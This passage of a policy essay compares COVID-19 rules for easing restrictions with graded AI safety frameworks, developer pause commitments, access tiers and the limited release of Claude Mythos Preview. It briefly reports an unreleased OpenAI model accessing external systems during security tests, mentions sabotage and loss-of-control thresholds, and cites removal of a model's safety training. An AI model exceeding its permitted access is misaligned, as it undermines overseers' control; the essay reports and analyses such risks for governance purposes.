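The estimates are very uncertain, but at face value, lifting more than reversed the effect of five of the seven measures. After governments lifted bans on public events, for example, the likely range for the change in R runs from a 3% fall to a 50% rise, which is consistent with either a complete reversal or none. Only three of the 14 changes are statistically significant: the fall after banning events, and the rises after reopening schools and allowing larger gatherings. The eighth measure, limits on international travel, had no clear effect in either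 direction by day 28.

Governments usually imposed stay-at-home orders last, when schools and many workplaces had already closed, so the 3% is only what the orders added and doesn't mean they were useless. Li and colleagues also estimated the effect of bringing measures back in combination. Banning events and gatherings would cut R by 29%. Closing workplaces as well would bring the cut to 38%, and adding limits on movement and a stay-at-home order would bring it to 52%. The two bans alone provide more than half of the full package's cut.

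The clearest difference between imposing and lifting measures was speed. R typically took eight days to complete 60% of its fall after a government imposed a measure, but 17 days to complete 60% of its rise after the government lifted one. A closure keeps customers out of a restaurant from the first day, but they can return gradually after it reopens. There are exceptions, such as South Korea, where R rose from 0.2 to 1.8 within a week in early May 2020, less than two weeks after the government relaxed distancing, according to *Transmission dynamics and control of two epidemic waves of SARS-CoV-2*.

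### Studies that found a weaker rebound

In *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2*, Huisman, Scire and colleagues (2022) estimated R for 170 countries and followed changes in the rules until May 2021. They used the Oxford stringency index, which combines a country's closures and other restrictions into one score. They compared each week's change in the score with the change in R that week and over the following one and two weeks. In Europe, R fell when governments tightened the rules, and fell further the more they tightened them. When governments relaxed the rules, R followed no consistent pattern on any continent.

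Timing may explain part of the difference between Huisman and colleagues' results and those of Li and colleagues. Huisman and colleagues stopped tracking R two weeks after the week of each change, when it would have completed only about 60% of its rise.

A study of a single US state found a similar pattern. Lee, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Geographical Variation in SARS-CoV-2 Transmission Potential in Massachusetts*, estimated R for each period between major policy changes in 2020. R fell by 14.7% after the state closed schools and restricted gatherings in March. It did not change significantly after any of the three reopening phases, which began on 18 May, 8 June and 6 July, although it rose slightly in several regions after the second and third.

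This is weak evidence that reopening was harmless. Each estimate of R is an average over only the three or four weeks after a phase began. If R climbs as slowly as Li and colleagues found, a three-week average captures only about 40% of the eventual rise. A phase that eventually raised R by 11% would appear to raise it by 4% or 5%, which would be hard to distinguish from zero in this study. Lee and colleagues also assumed that 2.9 days pass between a case and the cases it causes, a figure for the later Omicron variant. Assuming such a short interval pulls estimates of R towards 1 and makes changes look smaller, though they report that a longer interval made little difference to their weekly estimates.

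### Why R did not always return to its old value

People may have stayed careful after governments relaxed strict measures. *Reduction in mobility and COVID-19 transmission* compared transmission with people's movements in 52 countries and found that the relationship changed in 80% of them after the relaxation. In those countries, movement typically explained 74% of the variation in transmission before the change and only 30% after. Where a clear link remained, the same amount of movement went with less transmission than before, presumably because people kept more distance and wore masks more when they went out.

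Some of that care was compulsory. In *Correlations of mobility and Covid-19 transmission in global data*, Bergman and Fishman (2023) also found that the link between mobility and transmission weakened over the summer of 2020 and was weaker where governments required face coverings. Voluntary caution could not always replace a lockdown. Huisman and colleagues found that R was still clearly above 1 before the lockdown in 15 of the 19 European countries that imposed one in spring 2020.

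Contact surveys from Greece suggest that roughly half of a lockdown's effect can remain after the rules are loosened. *Social Contact Patterns and Age Mixing before and during COVID-19 Pandemic, Greece* estimates that people's reduced contacts cut R by 79% to 91% during three lockdowns, and by 36% to 60% when the rules were looser. However, the study assumes a pre-pandemic R of 2.38, which requires a cut of 58% to stop infections growing. Among the periods with looser rules, only the one in which people reduced their contacts most reached that threshold.

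Governments also tend to lift restrictions when infections are low. Huisman and colleagues point out that by then governments usually have testing, contact tracing and quarantine that they lacked when they imposed the restrictions. Reopening under these conditions is therefore not simply the reverse of closing during a surge.

Caution and contact tracing would make the rebound smaller. In other cases, a rebound may have happened but researchers could not measure it because governments changed several rules at once. Liu, Morgenstern and colleagues (2021) found in *The impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions on SARS-CoV-2 transmission across 130 countries* that governments tended to introduce similar measures together. Their estimates for individual measures also depended on whether they included data from after restrictions peaked in mid-April 2020.

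Governments impose restrictions because infections are rising, which can make a useful measure look harmful. In *Assessing the effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission in Spain*, García-García, Herranz-Hernández and colleagues (2022) found that restrictions as a whole lowered R in seven provinces, but that curfews seemed to raise it slightly. The researchers suggest that people may have gathered at home instead. It is at least as likely that regions imposed curfews when the epidemic was already getting worse.

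Researchers and officials may have checked too early to see the effect of lifting restrictions. Hospital admissions in Colorado had not increased 18 days after the state's stay-at-home order ended in spring 2020. But infected people took about 13 days to reach hospital, so the data reflected infections from only the first five days without the order, according to *Estimating the Impact of Statewide Policies to Reduce Spread*. The Colorado team also revised its estimate of how much early distancing had cut contacts, from 45% to 65% and then, a month later, to 52%.

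### Designing a trigger

An authority that moves to a lower restriction level can't know in advance how far R will rise. *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, an earlier study for Austin, notes this uncertainty and assumes a fixed amount of relaxation. The authority therefore needs an indicator that shows the rise early and thresholds that leave enough time to respond.

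Yang and colleagues chose daily hospital admissions as the indicator for Austin because case counts vary with the amount of testing, deaths come weeks after infection, and the number of patients in hospital depends partly on how long they stay.

Austin's system used the same thresholds in both directions, so the city would leave the red stage once admissions fell below 120 a day. The city also had to stay in each stage for at least two weeks. Without that minimum, the rules could have switched back and forth every few days when admissions were close to 120.

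To find the thresholds, Yang and colleagues gave each day a penalty of 1 in the blue stage, 10 in yellow, 100 in orange and 1,000 in red. A computer searched for the thresholds with the lowest average penalty over 300 simulated epidemics that also kept at least 95% of the epidemics within the area's 331 intensive-care beds for COVID-19 patients. The researchers tested the chosen thresholds on 300 new simulations. The penalties are a value judgement, since they make one day in red as bad as ten in orange. They help explain why 85% of the simulations were in orange on 1 January 2021 and only 15% in red.

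The result was a compromise between spending too long in red and overfilling intensive care. With the Harvard Global Health Institute's proposed trigger, which used new cases, intensive care never overfilled in the simulations, but the median time in red was 42 days instead of 14. Thresholds set to protect hospital beds in general, without regard to intensive care, led to a median of no red days, but intensive care overfilled in 20% of simulations.

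Austin's winter was harder than in the simulations. In October 2020, the city's hospitals lowered their estimate of intensive-care capacity from 331 beds to 200 because they were short of staff and had more patients with other illnesses. Yang and colleagues recalculated the thresholds and found that the orange and red stages should start earlier. The city waited to announce this until admissions were rising because it feared that an abrupt change would undermine public trust. Austin entered red on 23 December, and the number of intensive-care patients peaked just below 200 on 12 January. The system had kept intensive care within capacity, but the city stayed in red for 48 days, more than three times the median in the original simulations.

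By March 2021, the county that includes most of Austin had recorded 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 for Texas as a whole. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the alert system. Their comparison doesn't adjust for age or wealth, so it doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the system.

### How long to wait between steps

Officials need to wait until the effect of one step-down is visible before they decide on the next. Otherwise, they base the second step on data from before the first.

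Suppose officials watch the seven-day average of hospital admissions, and infected people take 13 days to reach hospital, as in Colorado. After each step in easing restrictions, it takes 13 + 7 = 20 days before the average covers only people infected since that step. Suppose also that R is 0.8 under the current rules, that each step immediately raises it by 25%, and that a generation of infection lasts a week. The first step brings R to 1, the second to 1.25 and the third to 1.56. The table compares steps two weeks apart with steps four weeks apart, starting from 1,000 new infections a week.

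| Day | Steps two weeks apart | Infections a week | Steps four weeks apart | Infections a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Step 1 | 1,000 | Step 1 | 1,000 |
| 14 | Step 2; admissions still falling | 1,000 | No change | 1,000 |
| 28 | Step 3; admissions level | 1,600 | Step 2; admissions level | 1,000 |
| 34 | Admissions rising; officials reverse step 3 | 2,300 | No change | 1,200 |
| 48 | R still 1.25 | 3,600 | Admissions rising; officials reverse step 2 | 1,900 |
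| 54 | Admissions still rising; officials reverse step 2 | 4,300 | R back at 1 | 1,900 |

Infections more than quadruple before officials get R back to 1 with the shorter interval, and nearly double with the longer one. Much of the difference arises because officials blame the wrong step. When admissions rise on day 34, step 3 has been in place for only six days and cannot yet have affected them, but officials who reverse the latest change will leave step 2 in place for another 20 days.

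The 20 days are a minimum, because R changes gradually. If R takes 17 days to make 60% of its rise, most of the effect becomes visible only after about 37 days, just over five weeks. England left five weeks between steps 2 and 3 of its 2021 reopening. A faster indicator, such as the random swab tests that Eales and colleagues used, allows a shorter interval. Austin's two-week minimum was too short for a system that relied on hospital admissions, although the city actually spent 48 days in red and then 32 in orange.

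Infections can grow undetected while an authority waits. At an R of 1.25 they nearly double in 20 days, and at an R of 1.56 they grow about 3.6-fold in the same period. An authority should therefore loosen restrictions only when its hospitals could cope with that much growth, which usually means setting a lower threshold for loosening than for tightening. Yang and colleagues set the two thresholds equal, so their search could not show whether a lower threshold for loosening would have worked better.

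None of this justifies waiting to tighten restrictions, because infections grow further with each week of delay. Italy's red-zone rules distinguished between tightening restrictions and lifting them.

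## Proposals for graded restrictions on AI

El Bcheraoui and colleagues searched for criteria for relaxing pandemic restrictions and found that planners had written far more about tightening them. Most proposals for restricting AI in stages have the same imbalance. The proposals differ mainly in what they rank, which may be a model's abilities, its expected harm, its users, the severity of an incident or the speed of development.

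### Anthropic's capability thresholds

By December 2025, twelve AI developers had published policies in which they promise to put certain safeguards in place if a model gains certain dangerous abilities, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in 2023. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds.

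| Threshold | What crosses it | What Anthropic plans |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | A model that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | Keep or improve current safeguards, such as classifiers that block requests and protection against theft of the model |
| New chemical or biological weapons | A model that can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Apply the same safeguards to more kinds of use; advise governments on detection and response |
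| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | A model with enough access and autonomy that it could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a global catastrophe | Publish reports on the model's abilities and tendencies, and on how the company monitors it |
| Automated research | A model that can do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top research teams | Much stronger security, logs of all critical development work, outside review |

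These are separate hazards rather than steps on a single scale like New Zealand's alert levels, so a model could cross the fourth threshold before the second.

Anthropic does not fix in advance which tests determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its most detailed definition is for the research threshold, which a model crosses if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. For example, if training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. At double speed, one year would bring two years of progress, an 81-fold gain.

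Anthropic revised this definition in April and July 2026, and admits that it has been hard to make measurable. Under the July wording, steady or slowing progress does not meet the definition, even if progress would be far slower without AI. In the autumn, the company said it had met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

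Crossing the threshold does not automatically stop development. Anthropic used to promise a pause if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that if only careful companies stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues recount that the policy director of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, worried that without clear thresholds the risk could rise gradually with no obvious moment to act.

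Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on its rivals. If it has a model past the research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The delay also ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its close rivals can make such an argument, it promises to wait until it can make one too.

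A delay that ends with better safeguards can have a lasting effect, because the safeguards remain after release. If the delay ends because a rival has caught up, the model is as dangerous as before. This is similar to a region leaving lockdown because infections next door have risen to match its own. The argument for ending the delay is that holding back one model prevents little harm once people can get an equally capable one elsewhere, which is fair if the rival will release its model anyway. But if two companies follow the same rule and are level with each other, the rule requires neither to wait, because neither has a lead. In cases its promises do not cover, Anthropic adds only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

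There is no rule for relaxing the safeguards themselves. Anthropic promises to keep its safeguards against known chemical and biological weapons at least as strong over time. This makes sense, because restricting a model does not reduce the capability that triggered the restriction, so something else has to improve before the developer can safely widen access. Austin's COVID-19 restrictions, by contrast, helped to reduce hospital admissions, and the city could relax them when admissions fell.

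Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the safeguards are adequate. The board and an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals' models already pose. For models past the research threshold, the company must get an outside review if it removes important information from the public version of its risk report. The reviewers can publish criticism but cannot block a release.

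### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also put safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends whether it is safe enough to release. Senior management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The restriction therefore ends when senior managers accept that the safeguards are good enough, a standard that leaves much to their judgment. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if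 rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar protections, so OpenAI, like Anthropic, can relax its restrictions because of what a competitor does.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal security tests. It paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and began rewriting the framework that sets its general rules for restrictions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The pause was in force while the company revised these rules.

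### Tiers based on expected harm

The companies' thresholds depend mostly on what a model can do, but Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, suggest classifying models by how likely they are to cause harm and how severe it would be. Their memo draws on an expert meeting organised by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Their four example tiers are acceptable, risky, dangerous and unacceptable. In their illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable.

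Under this system, a model can move down a tier as well as up, based on the same estimate of risk. Some safeguards would apply to every model in a tier, while others would move a model into a lower one. For example, a safeguard that prevented four out of five cases of serious harm would reduce a 5% risk to 1%, moving the model from unacceptable to acceptable. If people then found a reliable way around the safeguard, the risk would return to 5% and the model would move back up. Developers would reassess the tier repeatedly, from before training until after release, so they would have a chance to notice such a change.

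It is hard to tell a 1% risk from a 5% risk, though. Caputo and colleagues accept that some dangers, such as losing control of an AI system, are too uncertain to estimate usefully in numbers. For these, they recommend detailed scenarios and, if those fail too, capability tests. Such tests show only the minimum a model can do, since a better-designed test might reveal more.

Cybersecurity suits their approach best, because minor attacks will probably come before major ones and organisations already report many attacks. A count of reported attacks would give AI regulators a trigger closer to Austin's hospital admissions, since it would measure actual harm. Like hospital admissions, though, it would rise only after people had been harmed.

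Caputo and colleagues want the boundaries between tiers to reflect how much risk society will accept. They note that, without regulation, AI companies are making this political choice themselves.

### Tiers for users

A developer can also relax a model's restrictions for only some users, as OpenAI does for vetted security users through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. The company can correct a mistake by moving one customer to a more restricted level without affecting the others, whereas Italy's government had to change the colour of a whole region. But checks on individual users do not show that the least restricted model is safe for the general public, so opening it to everyone would be a different decision.

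Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access to AI models, run by independent bodies such as national AI safety institutes. The first tier, for learning, would offer models with deliberately limited abilities that anyone could use anonymously or download. The second, for research and development, would check users more strictly as the models become more capable. The third would cover the most powerful models, which only vetted organisations could use, through a service that records their activity and can cut off their access.

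An evaluation body would score each model on four scales: its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of errors in its field, and its purpose and demonstrated safety. The highest of the four scores would set the model's tier. A powerful model would therefore stay out of the first tier even if its developer advertised it as a teaching aid. Models would also move up more easily than down, because one high score is enough to raise a model's tier, but all four must be low enough to lower it.

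The proposal includes an unusually clear condition for ending a restriction. If a developer has not yet shown that its model is safe, the regulator can place the model one tier higher until the developer supplies the evidence. The evidence reverses only this one-tier increase, so a model that belongs in the third tier because of its capability stays there even with excellent safety evidence.

It is less clear whether such a model could move down as it ages. Toh and Jain reserve the third tier for models "at or near the frontier", which suggests that a model would fall to the second tier once newer ones overtook it. But they want tests of dangerous capabilities to decide the boundary, and a model that can help with a biological weapon doesn't lose that ability when newer models appear.

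A regulator that mistakenly placed a dangerous model in the first tier could not move it up once people had downloaded it. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model, for less than $200 in computing. They also expect some developers in some countries to publish powerful models regardless of the rules, so they claim only that tiers would make this rarer and more expensive.

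### Emergency levels

Other proposals, like pandemic alert systems, set restrictions in response to an incident. In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) suggested that developers prepare options between leaving a released model alone and shutting it down, such as restricting certain users or features.

China has gone furthest towards formal emergency levels. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines for emergencies involving generative AI, which define ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. The guidelines follow the four phases China also uses for natural disasters and public health emergencies: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. They mostly concern harmful content and security failures. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues want regulators to prepare for catastrophes too, by requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities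 and to decide in advance what they will do at each threshold.

One model for graded restrictions is a voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise. It has "yellow lines" that call for more protection and oversight, and "red lines" that can lead to limits on further development or release. These lines would prompt action before an incident, whereas a severity level describes an incident that has already begun.

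Early response depends on fast reporting. California requires large developers to report incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours. From January 2027, New York will require reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. The European Union's voluntary code allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. These limits are all shorter than the nine days or more that European governments typically needed to see whether a COVID-19 measure was working. However, someone first has to notice the incident and connect it to an AI model.

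Zhang, Kodama and colleagues propose suspending or restricting access to the model in the response phase. Such measures have small precedents. Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people in February 2024 after problems with its output. In early 2026, Chinese regulators restricted the use of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, at state-owned companies and government agencies over data security concerns.

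For the recovery phase, they recommend investigating what went wrong without assigning blame, updating safety policies and rehearsing past incidents. They give no test for restoring access, so a developer could follow all this advice and still not know whether to switch the model back on. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes among its research priorities the related problem of how to change AI governance after an emergency, so that the response amounts to more than "shallow, local patches".

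If a developer suspends a model and the attacks stop, that may show only that the suspension worked. Governments faced the same problem when infections fell during a lockdown. Before lifting the suspension, the developer needs evidence that the model would be safe in use, for example from tests with a small group of users.

### A speed limit on AI development

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to restrict how fast companies develop AI as well as who can use it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that safety work needed time to catch up with AI's abilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he set out five principles for a US law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of frontier development. He opposes a general pause because he considers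 it infeasible and does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps to build a better one and progress keeps accelerating. A company would have to wait before using a much stronger new model to help build the next. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days in the law, while Anthropic has begun with 14 days. Constantin reports that Anthropic's wait applies to any model that advances the frontier, and that Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may get longer.

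A wait limits how many times a company can repeat the cycle in a year. Even if training were instantaneous, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 cycles, a 60-day wait six and a 90-day wait four. The limit therefore matters most if AI makes research extremely fast. If a new generation takes six months to build, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 8% and a 90-day wait by about half. Researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait, so the actual slowdown would be smaller.

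The wait ends on a fixed date. Italy's red zones also had a minimum period, but at the end of it the health ministry reviewed the figures before relaxing any restrictions. The risk assessments required in Amodei's plan could serve as that review, because companies would have to do one whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Without a review, a company could discover a serious fault on day 13 and still be free to use the model on day 15.

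Anthropic has adopted two other restrictions that depend on progress. It has postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its work on security and alignment by then. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers get better at detecting misuse. These conditions are more useful than a date because Anthropic has to improve something before it lifts the restrictions. But Constantin's account gives no figure for either condition, so outsiders cannot check whether the company has met them. The pandemic plans that required a "consistent" fall in cases were hard to check for the same reason.

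Anthropic plans to publish a framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The first delay is due to end around the same time, so Anthropic may have to decide whether to extend it before outsiders have seen any general rules.

A voluntary wait also does not slow other companies. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The day before he published his essay, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. A rival that does not wait can use the six weeks to catch up, which is a good reason for a law that binds everyone.

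### Capability limits and the charge of regulatory capture

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman instead proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). To pass each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Each restriction would therefore have a condition for ending it, which most of the other proposals lack, but someone would still have to judge the safeguards.

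The limits also need a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A perplexity of ten means that the model's prediction of the next word is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected to this measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), though he published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily manipulate it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is the most serious for a speed limit, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company close to the limit could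 keep making its models more powerful while its score hardly changed.

According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which means companies shaping regulation for their own benefit. Karpf (2026) had raised a similar concern in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, although he supports regulation. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

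Parts of the plan fit the charge poorly. A wait before using much stronger models would affect the leading companies first and give those behind them time to catch up. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei supports letting states pass stricter laws in most areas and opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. A company looking for protection would be more likely to ask for the opposite. The charge is stronger for details such as which models count as "much stronger", because regulators would depend on the leading companies for much of the information they need to decide.

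Mowshowitz supports Amodei on state laws and liability, but thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are "woefully inadequate" and that the company speeds up the race by taking part in it. On this view, the restrictions are too weak regardless of who benefits from them.

Congress may soon consider the question. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and their leaders have supported AI legislation, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

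## Claude Mythos Preview: access for selected defenders first

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. The model was better than nearly all human experts at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

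### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of the video program FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to go from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine.

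*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, which was publicly available at the time. Nobody was defending the test network, so a real attack would have been harder.

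The model's hacking ability came with better reasoning about code, which also makes a model useful to programmers. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for hacking. To release the coding ability without the hacking ability, Anthropic needed safeguards that could distinguish attackers from ordinary users. Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), stated that no company yet had strong enough safeguards. Anthropic promised a general release once it had developed them, but gave no test for deciding when they were good enough.

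### How access widened

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 12 launch partners and over 40 other organisations | Mythos Preview |
| 19 May | IBM | Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, once they met security requirements | Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | The public | Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards |
| 9 June | A small number of Glasswing partners | Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards |
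| 6 October | Security professionals who qualify for one of three access tiers | Several models, including Mythos 5.1 |

The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Their software runs on a large share of the world's computers, so one fix can protect many people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the June group added industries such as power, water and healthcare. The company estimated that a major attack on most of these new partners could affect more than 100 million people.

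In the same announcement, on 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed the safeguards needed for a general release. It released Fable 5 a week later. It had doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before, so the work was presumably almost finished, but nobody outside the company could have predicted the release date from what it had published.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable 5's new safeguards include classifiers that block harmful requests and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find security flaws. To leave a margin for error, they also block some requests that are probably harmless. The public therefore got most of the model's abilities without the one that had worried Anthropic. Glasswing partners kept their head start in finding flaws after the public release, except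 when both models were suspended in the second half of June.

### Access outside the approved group

Some people gained access to the restricted model without permission on the day Anthropic announced it. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, a small group on a private Discord channel guessed the model's web address. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, adds that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group used information from an earlier leak at another company. The group still had access when Bloomberg reported on it later in April.

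The group that got in through a contractor's access had reportedly not used the model for attacks, and Anthropic said it had found no effect on its core systems. But the restriction had failed, and the harm was small because of who got in. A criminal group with the same access could have started looking for flaws on launch day, only weeks after the first partners.

### Comparing firms with and without access

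Mosk, an economist, used public records to estimate what the approved firms did with their head start. A published software flaw normally gets a standard identifier and a record that lists the date, the affected company and often the finder. Mosk collected all 176,384 such flaws published from January 2024 to October 2026, and another 720 that appear only in China's national database.

Mosk mainly compared the growth in disclosures at 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM) with the growth at 267 Chinese firms, over the six months before and after the launch. Anthropic bars companies controlled from China, so none of the Chinese firms could join at any stage. Mosk attributed the difference in growth to Mythos, which is right only if disclosures would have grown by the same percentage in both groups without it.

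Disclosures by the Glasswing firms rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms. The average Glasswing firm had published 29 flaws a month, so the increase was about 36 more a month. Disclosures of flaws that could do the most damage rose about two and a half times. The increase was about as large for problems such as missing permission checks, which no automatic test can confirm, as for flaws that make a program crash. The model was evidently finding more than easy or trivial bugs.

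The median time between reserving an identifier for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months did not change. Both findings count against the alternative explanation that the firms were publishing old flaws they already knew about.

More discoveries did not seem to slow repairs. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to software companies, records how long each company takes to fix a flaw. Relative to other companies, Glasswing firms fixed these flaws at least about as fast as before, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The organisations that distribute Linux had no access to Mythos, yet their median time to pass on a fix stayed at one day.

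Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers, many of whom earn rewards for reporting flaws. A researcher who had worked only on Glasswing firms' software in 2024 reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch than one who had never worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' software. These researchers were no more likely to stop working, so some of the benefit may have spread to firms without Mythos. The numbers are small, however. For the 981 researchers who had worked mainly on Glasswing software, the drop is about one flaw every two years, and part of it may continue a decline that had begun in 2025.

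### How much of the increase was due to Mythos

Anthropic chose large American companies with strong security teams. These companies might have found more flaws in 2026 anyway, for example by adopting other AI tools early. Mosk found no significant difference in trend between the two groups before the launch, and no effect when he tested a false launch date one year earlier. The result changed little when he left out any one Glasswing firm.

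The Chinese firms are an awkward comparison group. Five companies, mostly makers of routers and other hardware, account for about two thirds of the group's flaws. Chinese law also requires companies to report flaws to a ministry within two days and forbids researchers from publishing details before a fix exists. These rules date from 2021, so they would bias the result only if China began applying them more strictly around April 2026. Mosk found no sign of this. Chinese companies published more of their own flaws after the launch (62 a month, up from 46), and independent organisations also published more. But public records cannot show flaws that the authorities kept secret. Adding Russian firms is a weak test of the result, because they contributed only ten flaws.

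A comparison with 26 large firms outside China avoids the problem of Chinese rules, but it shows an increase of only about 40%, with wide uncertainty. It has to stop in May, before some of those firms could have joined Glasswing, so it leaves out the months when disclosures rose most. Some of the 26 may also have been among the unnamed organisations that got access in April, which would make the estimate too low.

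Another check separates the effect of Mythos from that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February and which Chinese firms also could not use. This lowers the estimated increase due to Mythos from 120% to about 63%. The lower figure is probably an underestimate, because several partners were already using Mythos in March, and that month's increase is attributed to Opus.

The records of who found each flaw are another reason for caution about the 120% figure. The average Glasswing firm's own staff found about 4 flaws a month before the launch and 32 after it, an eightfold rise that is hard to explain without Mythos. But flaws credited to individuals with no listed employer also tripled, from 11 a month to 33, mostly because of newcomers. Outside researchers did not have Mythos, but many were perhaps using public AI models, so the 120% probably includes some progress that would have happened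 without Glasswing.

Taken together, the checks support a substantial effect, but "more than doubled" is at the upper end of what they justify.

### Whether attackers used the extra flaws

Publishing a flaw helps attackers as well as defenders, because many users are slow to install the fix. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. Mosk estimates that this share fell by about 0.9 percentage points after the launch, relative to the Chinese firms.

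The number of exploited flaws did not change, so this may be a smaller gain in safety than it sounds. Suppose companies publish 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, or 1.4%. If the companies then publish 2,200 and attackers still exploit 14, the share falls to about 0.6%, even though no attacks were prevented. Greater disclosure alone can therefore explain most of the fall. Mosk makes the same point and treats the fall as suggestive.

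The steady number is still good news, because it means attackers did not rush to use the extra flaws. It isn't very precise, since so few flaws are exploited. It rules out a doubling but not a moderate change in either direction. Mosk used the 26 large non-Chinese firms as the comparison and counted exploited flaws only among those published by May, so the result covers just the first two months after the launch.

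Glasswing can reduce attacks only if defenders find the flaws that attackers would otherwise have used. The best sign of this would be fewer zero-days, which are flaws that attackers are already using when the flaws become public, but their number did not fall. Attackers had probably prepared most of that year's zero-days before April, so any benefit would take longer to appear.

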